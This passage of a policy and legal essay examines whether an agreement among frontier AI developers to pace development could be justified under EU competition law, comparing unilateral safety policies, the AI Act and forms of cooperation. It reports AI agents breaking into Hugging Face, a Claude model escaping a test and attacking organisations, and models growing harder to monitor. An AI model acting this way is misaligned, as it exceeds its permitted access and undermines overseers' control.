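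Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead and needs five months to show that the risk is contained. Its own policy would cover at most the first three, until its lead ran out. An agreement that also held back its rivals could cover the remaining two. But if Anthropic needed only two months, its own policy would be enough, and an agreement would not make it any more careful.

The last row of the table describes the race that developers say they fear. Anthropic has promised the least for that situation, so a joint commitment could add the most there.

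### What the clauses prove

These clauses do not prove that competition weakens unilateral promises, though the developers would cite them as proof. Anthropic writes in its current policy that a situation in which a careful developer pauses and careless ones overtake it "has not yet arisen". It changed its policy to prepare for that situation.

Anthropic nevertheless gave up a stricter promise and named its rivals' behaviour as the reason. How much it gave up is disputed. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, defends the revision in a personal capacity. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Critics think Anthropic broke its promise, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that some of them now think no developer's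 safety commitments are worth anything.

Both accounts slightly support the developers' case. If the old promise was firm, Anthropic abandoned it and gave competition as its reason. If the promise always had an exit, Anthropic was never willing to bind itself unconditionally. Either way, an authority could not treat the policy as a reliable substitute for a contract. The Commission considers companies' incentives under its 2004 guidelines, so an honest expectation of competitive pressure carries some weight even before that pressure occurs.

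But a company that simply wanted more freedom would write much the same clause. Developers also have a reason to produce evidence of erosion if they know it could help them get an exemption. The clauses of April 2025 and February 2026 are more credible in this respect because they predate September's public calls for a joint slowdown.

An authority could learn much more from one decision explained in Anthropic's Risk Reports than from a general clause about rivals. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead partly because rivals are creating similar risks anyway, it must compare its models and safeguards with theirs and explain how the comparison affected its decision.

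### Evidence that pressure cuts safety

The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that OpenAI's 2025 revision of its risk framework came shortly after reports that it had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, its flagship model of 2023. Shorter reviews are not necessarily worse, and OpenAI was moving towards faster, automated tests. To blame competition, an authority would need to know what problems the longer reviews caught, and whether OpenAI shortened them to meet a launch date that a rival had forced on it.

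Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that, in the same revision, OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. This narrowed the policy, but the revision alone does not show why OpenAI made the change. A company may drop a risk because it is expensive to address while rivals ignore it, because it now thinks the risk is smaller, or because it thinks the risk belongs under different rules.

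The most serious lapse had a different explanation. OpenAI was not running its monitoring system on the model involved when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Haste may have contributed to the mistake, but Pachocki did not blame a rival. An agreement to slow down might have given OpenAI more time to notice the danger, but a better test might also have revealed it.

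In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). The signatories are well placed to know how their companies make decisions, and it is unlikely that so many would have signed if they thought their employers' own policies were enough. But the statement does not show that a particular company skipped a particular test to beat a rival. Critics objected that the industry could in theory stop the work itself instead of asking Washington to do so, and a competition authority would say the same.

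Amodei describes the pressure more directly in *The Adolescence of Technology*. In a passage that Lockwood quotes, he writes that the intensity of the commercial race "will make it increasingly hard to focus on addressing autonomy risks", meaning the risks of AI that acts on its own. This is a prediction by the head of a company that has since asked for permission to coordinate, so an authority would want internal documents to support it.

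Anthropic's revision is the only item in this evidence that a developer itself attributed to competition. The developers would need more evidence to prove that rivalry had already made their models less safe.

### Evidence of restraint

Developers have slowed down several times without a binding agreement. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI describes "great cost and delays" from the new security measures. Its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI introduced this monitoring even though a rival would save money by skipping it.

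Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* reports that on 28 September OpenAI delayed another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of concerns among its researchers. The model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. Its own standards had therefore kept a product it had planned to sell in October off the market, much as clause 3 of the example agreement would have done.

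Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that no particular incident prompted the delay and the company moved more than 100 technical staff to safety work. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial".

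*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cites an estimate by the evaluation institute METR that the length of software task AI can complete by itself doubles roughly every four months. The six-week delay is about a third of that time, so a rival that kept going would end up with a model that could handle tasks a little over a quarter longer. The delay is a real sacrifice, but a leading company can recover from it.

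Limiting access can cost a developer less. In November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in those fields have to apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. This arrangement resembles the limited release that an authority might propose instead of clause 3. It is good evidence that a developer will restrict dangerous uses on its own, but most customers can still buy the model, so it is weak evidence that a developer would give up sales.

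Axios reported on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the strongest could be safely released. The report supports the view that developers would voluntarily respect something like clause 3. It does not support the same view of clause 4, the cap on capability growth, because a developer can still use a model it withholds to help build the next one.

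Some of this restraint was also not purely unilateral. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of an earlier model, GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer. By mid-September, OpenAI had been talking to Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. It delayed GPT-6.1 Astra after those talks had begun, and Anthropic's postponement came later still, so neither delay is clear evidence of what the companies would have done if they had never discussed pacing. OpenAI's pause in the summer is better evidence, but it followed an attack by the company's own agents, which gave it an unusually strong reason to act.

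OpenAI also says that acting alone put it at a real competitive disadvantage. It revealed in November that it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. In the article disclosing the pause, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued that shared safety standards would prevent more cautious companies from falling behind, according to *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Developers can cite the pause as evidence that caution puts them behind competitors, and an authority can reply that OpenAI paused anyway. The size of the disadvantage would matter, and it should be measurable from OpenAI's sales and recruitment records.

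Two developers' good records may not protect the public from the others. Suppose each of four developers is 90% likely to wait until its safeguards are ready, and their decisions are independent. The chance that all four wait is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If an agreement raised each developer's likelihood of waiting to 98%, that chance would rise to about 92%. The real decisions are not independent, because the developers' policies refer to one another, and one careless release could allow the others to relax their safeguards. An authority that proposed unilateral policies as an alternative would therefore have to examine those of all four developers, including the least careful.

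### A promise to pause if others do

In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, the part of Anthropic that studies AI's effects on society, published *When AI builds itself*, an essay about AI systems that could design their own successors. The Institute argues that a pause by one developer "would change who the front-runner is" (quoted in Felstead) but would not create the wider deliberation it thinks is missing.

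A developer that pauses alone loses its lead only if the pause is long enough for a rival to catch up. A developer that is three months ahead can pause for two and stay ahead. If it pauses for six and nobody follows, a rival overtakes it, and the public may be no safer if that rival is less careful. The case for an agreement is strongest when developers are close together and the safety work takes longer than any of them could wait alone.

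The Institute also made a conditional promise on Anthropic's behalf: "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that the company's closest rivals did the same and outsiders could confirm it. An authority could suggest that all four developers publish the same sentence instead of signing a contract. That would restrict competition much less, because each developer could change its mind without paying a penalty.

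Four such promises might achieve nothing. The developers keep their word if all four pause, but also if none of them does, because the condition is then never met. Somebody still has to decide when the pause begins, which models it covers and when it ends. If the developers settle these points among themselves, they probably have an agreement under Article 101(1) after all. Settling them through public announcements might not help, since the plaintiffs in *Buist* already treat a public exchange of promises as an agreement under American law.

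One developer could, however, break the deadlock alone. It could pause for six weeks, let outside evaluators confirm the pause, and announce that it would resume on a fixed date unless its rivals had also paused. It would lose no more than six weeks, and its rivals could no longer say that nobody was willing to go first. This might work if each developer prefers to be careful when the others are. It would fail if a rival preferred to use the six weeks to get ahead. To show that a joint commitment is indispensable, the developers would therefore have to show that at least one of them would do so.

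The Institute said a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced developers, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and check on each other. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* describes this as "an extremely complex process of AI arms control". Even an agreement among four companies might not meet the condition if a strong rival in another country stayed outside. Anthropic's conditional promise also uses the word "expect", which leaves the company free to decide that circumstances have changed.

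In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published an open letter calling on all developers to pause certain training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. Felstead explains that none could be confident the others would follow.

That is a plausible reason, but the developers may also not have thought the danger great enough in 2023 to justify six months without training. Outsiders wrote the letter, it included no way to check compliance, and no developer had promised to follow it. Its failure is good evidence that a public appeal alone achieves little, but it does not show that a specific, verified promise from a leading developer would fail. By 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both delayed training, and Anthropic was publicly asking for the option to pause, so the developers' view of the danger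 had clearly changed.

### Whether competition already rewards safety

Some regulators would disagree with the developers about how competition affects AI risk. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, said in September 2026 that competition mitigates that risk. Her view matters because her department would handle a case under Article 101.

Competition can make AI safer because a customer whose model leaks data or ignores instructions can switch suppliers. Developers also copy each other's improvements. Anthropic promises in its policy to make "a significant effort" to match a rival's better safeguard if it can do so at a similar or lower cost, though it will not necessarily delay a model to do so. Altman matched Anthropic's promise on outside evaluators within hours. A developer that introduces a new safeguard can therefore raise the standard for others without an agreement. Liability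 also encourages caution, but less so when the damage would exceed the company's assets.

The Commission presumes that companies can act alone where there is demand. Customers already pay for models that are reliable, protect confidential information and follow instructions, so on this presumption developers would not need an agreement to make them. A clause requiring these qualities would probably fail the indispensability test.

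The presumption is weaker for harm to people other than the customer, which customers have little reason to pay to prevent. Amodei makes a similar distinction in the passage that Lockwood quotes. He accepts that the science of steering models has some commercial benefits, but expects the race to make it harder to work on autonomy risks. So Ribera's point holds for much of what people call AI safety, but is weakest for the catastrophes that developers use to justify a joint slowdown.

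Even so, developers sometimes address such harm. Anthropic expects to maintain adequate safeguards against known types of biological weapons whatever its rivals do, even if no customer pays specifically for them. For the minimum safeguards in clause 2, the developers would have to show that at least one of the other three would not do the same. They could point to a release that lacked the safeguards or a policy that did not promise them.

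Clause 3, the wait for an outside evaluator, would add to developers' own policies mainly when a rival was about to release a comparable model and a developer's policy let it stop waiting. An authority could therefore ask the developers to limit the clause to that situation. Acting alone is least convincing as an alternative to clause 4. None of the three companies has promised to keep the growth of its models' capability below a fixed rate, and a developer that did so alone would fall further behind every month that its rivals exceeded that rate.

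## Whether the AI Act and other regulation are enough

A developer that is alone in limiting the growth of its models' capability falls behind, but a law can impose the same limit on everyone. The EU's AI Act has imposed safety duties on the developers of the most capable models since August 2025. If the Act already makes the four developers do what the example agreement says, they do not need the agreement.

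### The rule on existing legal duties

In the sustainability chapter of its 2023 guidelines, the European Commission says that an agreement is not indispensable for complying with a specific obligation that EU or national law places on each company, because the legislator has already decided that each company must comply individually. For instance, washing-machine producers could not defend a joint phase-out of inefficient models if a regulation already banned those models.

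There are two exceptions. One applies when the law deals with only part of the market failure, for example where companies agree on a standard substantially higher than the legal one. The Commission does not put a figure on "substantially". If a regulation let a washing machine use 100 litres of water per wash, an agreed limit of 98 would hardly count, but a limit of 60 probably would.

The other exception applies when an agreement would let companies reach the legal goal sooner or at lower cost. The regulation must leave them room to make such an agreement, and they must still meet all its requirements.

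The Commission wrote the rule for sustainability agreements, but the reasoning behind it applies to any specific legal duty. The developers would have to show that each clause of the example agreement goes well beyond the AI Act or achieves the Act's aims faster or more cheaply.

### What the AI Act requires

The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose AI apply to "models with systemic risk". As the law firm Steptoe explains, a model belongs in this category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it. The Act presumes such capabilities in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control among the systemic risks.

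Article 55 gives the developer of such a model four duties:

- to evaluate the model with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it do harm;
- to assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- to protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

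The duty to mitigate covers risks from developing a model as well as selling or using it, as the text in RGPD's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* shows.

These duties are short and general. The details are in the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Independent experts drafted its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Each signatory divides every serious risk into tiers, usually according to what a model can do, and decides which safeguards each tier requires. It then goes ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if it judges the risk acceptable by its own criteria, with a margin for error. Before release, it sends the AI Office a report justifying this judgment.

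Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI have signed the whole code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, the relevant one here. Meta is the notable leading Western developer that has not signed, as Euronews (2026) reported in August. A developer that does not sign must still comply with Article 55 and prove its compliance another way, though signing does not conclusively prove compliance.

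The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model, and fine a developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A lawyer quoted by The Next Web pointed out that a developer risks a fine just for refusing an information request or blocking an evaluation. Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission can also request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

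In the summer of 2026, the EU amended the Act with the AI Omnibus, a package intended to simplify it. *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (EUbusiness, 2026) describes changes including a ban on AI systems that generate nude images of real people, a later deadline for national test schemes, and clearer powers for the AI Office over products that a developer builds on its own model. The Omnibus did not change Article 55, as Constantin points out, so the duties that matter for the example agreement are the original ones.

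### The five clauses compared with the Act

| Clause | What the Act and the code already require | What the clause would add |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tests | Each developer tests its own models and reports the results to the AI Office | The same tests for all four, and results shared with rivals |
| 2. Safeguards | Each developer reduces the risk to a level it has itself defined as acceptable | One minimum for all four |
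| 3. Release | Each developer decides when to release, and tells the AI Office whether outside evaluators influenced the decision | No release until an evaluator confirms that the safeguards work |
| 4. Pace | No limit, only forecasts and plans for the AI Office | A maximum rate of growth, and a pause for exceeding it |
| 5. Enforcement | Public investigations and fines for breaking the Act | Outside checks and private penalties for breaking the agreement |

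Shared tests fit the exception for cheaper or faster compliance. Article 55 calls for standardised methods, and four developers that build a test together do the work once instead of four times. The code's signatories also acknowledge the advantages of sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure, although they must respect EU law when they do so.

Sharing the results with rivals is harder to defend, because the AI Office already receives them from every signatory. The developers could reply that the AI Office has to protect confidential information, and that a rival whose model has the same flaw may need a warning within days. That would justify sending a warning about the flaw, perhaps through the AI Office, but not sharing the full test scores. The signatories could propose such a warning system in their existing taskforce, which the AI Office chairs.

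Whether the minimum safeguards in clause 2 are indispensable depends on how high the minimum is. Since each signatory defines acceptable risk for itself, one with lax criteria might comply while using weaker safeguards than the other three would choose. But under the text by Samwald and colleagues, signatories also recognise that they will often need to adopt at least the state of the art. When one developer finds a better safeguard, the others may therefore have to follow, so the legal minimum can rise without an agreement. The four would have to show that this process is too slow or too uncertain. An agreed minimum that only matched the state of the art would largely repeat the law, and a lower minimum would not excuse anyone from complying with the law.

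Clause 3 goes beyond the code because it lets an evaluator block a release. However, an authority could point to a milder alternative in the code. After a release, signatories must generally give independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, and cannot normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. The developers would have to show that serious harm could occur before these evaluators found a fault and the developer corrected it.

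The Act has no equivalent of clause 4. Signatories estimate when their models will reach the next risk tier and describe their plans for developing a model over the next six months, so the AI Office can learn how fast they intend to go. They also promise to stop developing a model if its risk is unacceptable, which could end a particular training run. But a developer whose safeguards kept up could double its models' capability every month without breaking any rule on pace. This is the largest gap between the Act and the example agreement, but the developers would still have to prove that a cap is necessary to fill it.

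Whether the private penalty in clause 5 is indispensable depends on the clause it enforces. It would duplicate the public fine where a clause repeats the Act, but the AI Office cannot fine anyone under a clause that goes further, so only the developers can provide a penalty for breaking it.

### Models that stay inside the company

Developers increasingly use their strongest models internally, including to build the next ones, and it is unclear how far the Act applies to this use. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains that the Act covers only models on the EU market and excludes those that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on that market.

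The exclusion has limits. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, points out that it does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also explains that a model generally counts as on the market once its developer builds it into a product for sale. An exception for certain purely internal uses does not apply to models with systemic risk.

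This wording helps only partly, because it concerns a model that the developer has built into a product. Suppose a developer trains a model, gives no customer access to it, and has thousands of copies write code for its successor. This could be read as research, or as putting the model to work, in which case the Act applies. Recital 97 supports the second reading by saying that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, but a recital only helps with interpretation and does not create a duty by itself.

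The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model "might" count as placing it on the market, and that it would decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this did not provide enough legal certainty. He argued that the risk arises when the technology exists, not when a developer offers it to the public.

If the exemption covers internal use, the law leaves a gap, and the developers could invoke the exception for incomplete regulation. But of the three clauses on safeguards, release and pace, only clause 4 would cover a model that nobody releases, because clauses 2 and 3 concern releases. The gap therefore strengthens the case for clause 4, the clause that restricts competition most.

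An authority could still ask for a less restrictive agreement. To address the risk of agents escaping from a test environment, the developers could agree on how to build secure test environments and to notify each other of escapes. Neither measure would limit how capable their models become. Clause 4 would be necessary only against dangers that good containment cannot control, such as models improving faster than anyone can study them.

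### A duty that could cover everything

An opponent of the agreement could read Article 55 broadly and argue that clause 4 merely repeats the law. Article 55 requires developers to mitigate systemic risk, including risk from development. If improving models too fast creates such a risk, each developer arguably already has a legal duty to slow down.

However, the Commission's rule applies to *specific* obligations, and a general duty to mitigate risk is not very specific. Two developers could get identical test results, and one could wait ten weeks while the other released its model at once. Both might comply with the code, because each sets its own criteria. An authority that used Article 55 against the agreement should therefore be able to say what the article requires. If the AI Office had told every developer to wait for an evaluator once a model passed a certain threshold, clause 3 would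 be redundant. Without such an instruction, Article 55 is not a convincing substitute for the clause.

The developers would also risk contradicting themselves. Each signatory reports to the AI Office that its models' risks are acceptable. If it then told a competition authority that it would release dangerous models without the agreement, the authority would ask which statement was true.

The best argument that regulation is not enough is that much of the danger comes from the race as a whole. Under the code, a developer assesses the risks from its own model but does not have to show that releasing it won't push rivals to hurry. A developer could take full responsibility for its own models, as a broad reading of Article 55 might require, and still race because it wanted to win. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is then several times higher than under a common limit on capability research.

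### The EU inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The hacking incidents of summer 2026 are the first serious test of the AI Act. OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during a test and attacked three organisations. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo, Reuters) reports that the Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August.

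The companies first handed over documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office considered these documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests to developers concerned security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

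In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that a spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

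The Commission spent its first four months with enforcement powers asking questions. That is not slow for a regulator applying a new law to a new kind of incident. But at the rate of progress METR estimates, the models under investigation may be out of date before the Commission reaches a decision.

The inquiries could also settle what the Act covers. Some lawyers argue that both incidents fall under the research exemption because they happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world.

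The developers' argument for an agreement would depend on the outcome. If the Commission finds that the Act covers internal testing, they can hardly claim to need a contract to make each other test safely. If it finds that the exemption applies, or a court later rules that it does, they can cite that decision as confirmation of the gap. OpenAI and Anthropic might even argue that the Act does not apply to their tests and then cite this to defend their agreement. The two arguments are consistent, though an authority might not welcome both from the same companies.

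### Whether weak enforcement is a gap

Some critics think the Act will be ineffective even where it applies. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer and member of the Irish AI Advisory Council, told MLex that the Act is not enough to regulate frontier models and that fines are the most the AI Office can impose. This understates the AI Office's powers, since the Commission can also request that a model be withdrawn. The EU itself points to the threat of bans, according to AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026). But withdrawing a model from the market achieves little if the danger comes from a model its developer has never sold.

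The fines may also be too small. The maximum, three per cent of yearly turnover, is about eleven days' sales. A developer that expected to earn more than this by launching early could break the Act, pay the fine and still profit, unless the Commission also took the model off the market.

The Commission accepts that companies can agree to respect a binding international treaty that a state has signed but does not fully enforce. Their agreement falls outside Article 101(1) if it only commits them to sufficiently precise requirements in the treaty, such as a ban on child labour. The developers could argue that the same should hold for a poorly enforced AI Act.

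The comparison is weak because the Commission limits this exclusion to treaties and to precise requirements, and Article 55 is neither a treaty nor precise. For EU law, the Commission says each company must comply individually. It would also be odd for the Commission to exempt a restriction of competition because it had failed to enforce its own rules, when it could enforce them.

The developers would also have to argue that some of them would break the law but honour a contract. They would have some grounds for this, because under clause 5 outsiders would work inside each company and might discover a breach within days, whereas the AI Office depends heavily on what developers report. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, several civil-society groups complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. But the groups want the EU to build the capacity to check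 these declarations, including how much computing power developers use. Each developer could also invite inspectors in on its own, as Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to do in September.

Slow or understaffed enforcement is therefore a poor reason for a private agreement, except perhaps for a short time, because the AI Office can hire more staff if it is slow to examine a model's safeguards. A lack of legal power is a much better reason, because the Office cannot enforce a limit on how fast AI is developed unless a legislature has adopted one.

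### Whether legislators should set the limits

Many people think that only a legislature should limit how fast AI is developed. Hanley and Rao, and Karpf, whose objections to the September proposals were discussed earlier, distrust industry self-regulation. The Commission says that public policy and regulation should be the primary way to correct externalities, and agreements between companies the secondary one.

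Good reasons support this order. A legislature can bind developers that would refuse to sign an agreement. It can hear from customers, who have no say in a contract between suppliers. It also does not profit when weaker competition raises prices, whereas the four developers might choose the rate of growth that suits them best. Schinkel's warning that companies tend to agree on modest standards also applies.

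But the Commission's scheme leaves room for agreements between companies on whatever legislation does not cover. Legislation is also slow. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the duties for general-purpose models began to apply more than four years later. An agreement among four companies could take effect within weeks.

The developers' case is harder when a legislature has considered a limit and rejected it, because a private agreement would then impose what elected representatives refused. This is a serious democratic objection, but it fits badly into the indispensability test, which concerns whether the companies had a less restrictive way to obtain the benefit. The Commission's own example of a permissible gap is a standard higher than the legal one. The developers would therefore lose if a public rule already gave the same protection, or perhaps if one soon would, but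 not merely because the EU had chosen not to cap the pace of AI.

### Laws that do not exist yet

*The strongest AI bills yet*, from the AI policy publication Transformer (2026), compares three major proposals on frontier AI that members of the US Congress had put forward by December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Two overlap closely with the example agreement. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before the release of an advanced model, much like clause 3. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, which would serve the same purpose as clause 4. The third, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, sets no binding federal safety standards.

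None of these is law, and an authority probably could not treat one of them as a less restrictive alternative. An alternative must be something these companies could realistically carry out, and they cannot pass a statute. *MasterCard* is consistent with this, because the company could have adopted the Commission's alternative itself.

A bill can still affect the counterfactual, because if a law is about to take effect, the agreement's only benefit is the extra safety in the meantime. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would start 18 months after it passed. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028, ten months after the end of the period in which Amodei feared a major attack. The developers could reasonably ask for an exemption until the measures start, and they could write clause 4 to end on the day a public limit takes effect.

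Congress may also pass nothing. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that President Trump has called the existential risks of AI a "hoax". The Democrats have since won both chambers of Congress, which makes some legislation more likely, but Trump can still veto it. An authority could not assume that a law would come in time, but it could check whether the developers had supported the legislation or lobbied against it. Developers that had helped to defeat a law would have trouble claiming that they needed a joint commitment because the legislature was too slow.

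Some American states already regulate frontier AI developers. California's SB 53 requires large ones to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, due to apply from January 2027, imposes similar duties and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. These laws overlap with parts of clause 1 and make it riskier for a developer to ignore its own policy. But they close less of the gap than the AI Act does, because neither sets a common minimum of safeguards, gives an outside evaluator a veto or limits the pace of development. The Commission's rule on existing duties refers to EU or national law, so an American state law would count only as evidence of what developers would do without the agreement.

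### When a government orders or encourages an agreement

Public authorities could also remove the problem by requiring developers to slow down. Article 101 does not apply where national legislation requires the anti-competitive conduct, or where the legal framework leaves companies no room to compete, because the companies are then not acting on their own initiative. They also avoid liability if an authority compelled them to conclude an agreement.

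The European Commission says that companies remain responsible for their agreement if an authority merely encourages it or makes it easier, even if the purpose is to achieve a public goal through self-regulation. They also remain responsible if officials took part in the talks or knew about them.

Almost everything governments have done so far is encouragement, including the September speech reported in Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). Article 101 would still apply if the developers agreed on a cap at a meeting von der Leyen hosted. Her support might make the Commission reluctant to fine them, but it would not bind a national court hearing a customer's claim for damages.

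The Code of Practice does not protect such a cap either. It is voluntary, and the cooperation it recommends has to comply with EU law. Each developer can safely follow the Code's instructions on its own, but developers cannot treat its recommendation to cooperate as permission to agree on a cap.

Whether Article 101 applies to a legally required limit depends on what the law orders. If a law forbids each developer to exceed a certain rate of growth, each complies alone, and there is no agreement to exempt. If the law instead orders the developers to agree on a limit but lets them choose the rate, Article 101 could still apply to that rate, because the developers decide how far their agreement restricts competition.

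A single EU country could not easily solve the problem with a national law. In *CIF*, a 2003 case about Italian match producers, the Court of Justice held that a national competition authority must disregard a national law that requires companies to break the EU competition rules. The authority cannot fine the companies for past conduct that the law required, but it can fine them if they continue after its decision to disregard the law becomes final. An EU regulation would be much safer for the developers.

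It is uncertain whether an order from the US government would count, since the Commission's rule refers to national legislation and the cases behind it concern EU countries. The waiver that Amodei requested would permit the developers to coordinate but not require them to, so in Europe they would still be acting by choice and would need an exemption.

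## Whether the commitments must be binding, and how restrictive they may be

If the developers show that neither their own policies nor regulation would protect the public well enough or soon enough, they have shown that some cooperation is needed. To show that the example agreement is indispensable, they must also show that looser cooperation would achieve significantly less and that none of the five clauses is stricter than necessary.

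### Six forms of cooperation

Imagine that one of the four developers discovers that its new model can break out of a widely used kind of test environment. The four could respond together in at least six ways, listed here roughly from the least restrictive to the most:

| Form of cooperation | What it adds to safety | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety findings | The other three learn of the flaw and can look for it in their own models | Almost nothing, if they share no commercial information |
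| Common test standards | All four look for the flaw in the same way, so nobody can pass by choosing an easier test | The choice of tests |
| Public pledges | Each developer says what it will do if its model fails, and the public can hold it to that | Little, because a developer can still change its mind |
| Parallel contracts with an outside auditor | An outsider checks whether each developer has kept its word | Each developer's freedom to be the only judge of its models |
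| A binding minimum standard | No developer may release a model with the flaw, even if it would like to | Cheaper or faster models with weaker safeguards |
| A binding pause or cap on pace | Nobody builds a more capable model while the flaw has no known repair | Better models, including safe ones |

If a good repair for the flaw already exists, a minimum standard could require it, and a pause would add little. A pause adds much more if nobody knows how to repair the flaw and all more capable models are likely to have it.

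Developers already use some of the milder forms. Felstead describes the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It runs a voluntary information-sharing arrangement, but few details are public. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own safety tests on each other's models, but only after release, which was too late to prevent a dangerous release. They could also test unreleased models, but each company would then learn what its rival was about to sell.

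An outside auditor avoids that problem because it can inspect the unreleased model without the rival seeing it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* explains that the outside evaluators the company has promised to let in will come from several organisations. They will verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as the share of the company's AI research done by AI. If all four developers did this, the public would learn of a broken promise fairly quickly. But the auditors could not make a developer act on a bad result, which would require a binding commitment.

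### Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pause

The most developed proposal for a joint pause is *Coordinated pausing* (2023), by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. As Felstead summarises it, the scheme has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and releasing similar models, and does not publish related research.
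3. The other developers receive a notification, and they too pause work on similar models and withhold related research.
4. During the pause, the developers analyse the dangerous capability and put safety precautions in place.
5. Each developer resumes work only when it meets certain safety thresholds.

Step 3 is the hardest to justify, because one developer's failed test stops another developer's work. Suppose the investigation takes eight weeks. If all four developers stop, they lose 32 weeks of work in total. If only the developer whose model failed stops at first, the other three can receive a warning and test their own models for the same capability. If one of those models fails, two developers stop and lose 16 weeks in total, while the other two continue with models that passed.

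That is a much less restrictive way to deal with the same danger. To defend step 3 as written, the developers would have to show that a similar model could pass the test and still be dangerous, or that testing would take too long. The ban on publishing related research needs its own justification. The ban makes sense for instructions that would help someone build a weapon, but much less sense for a method of detecting the flaw.

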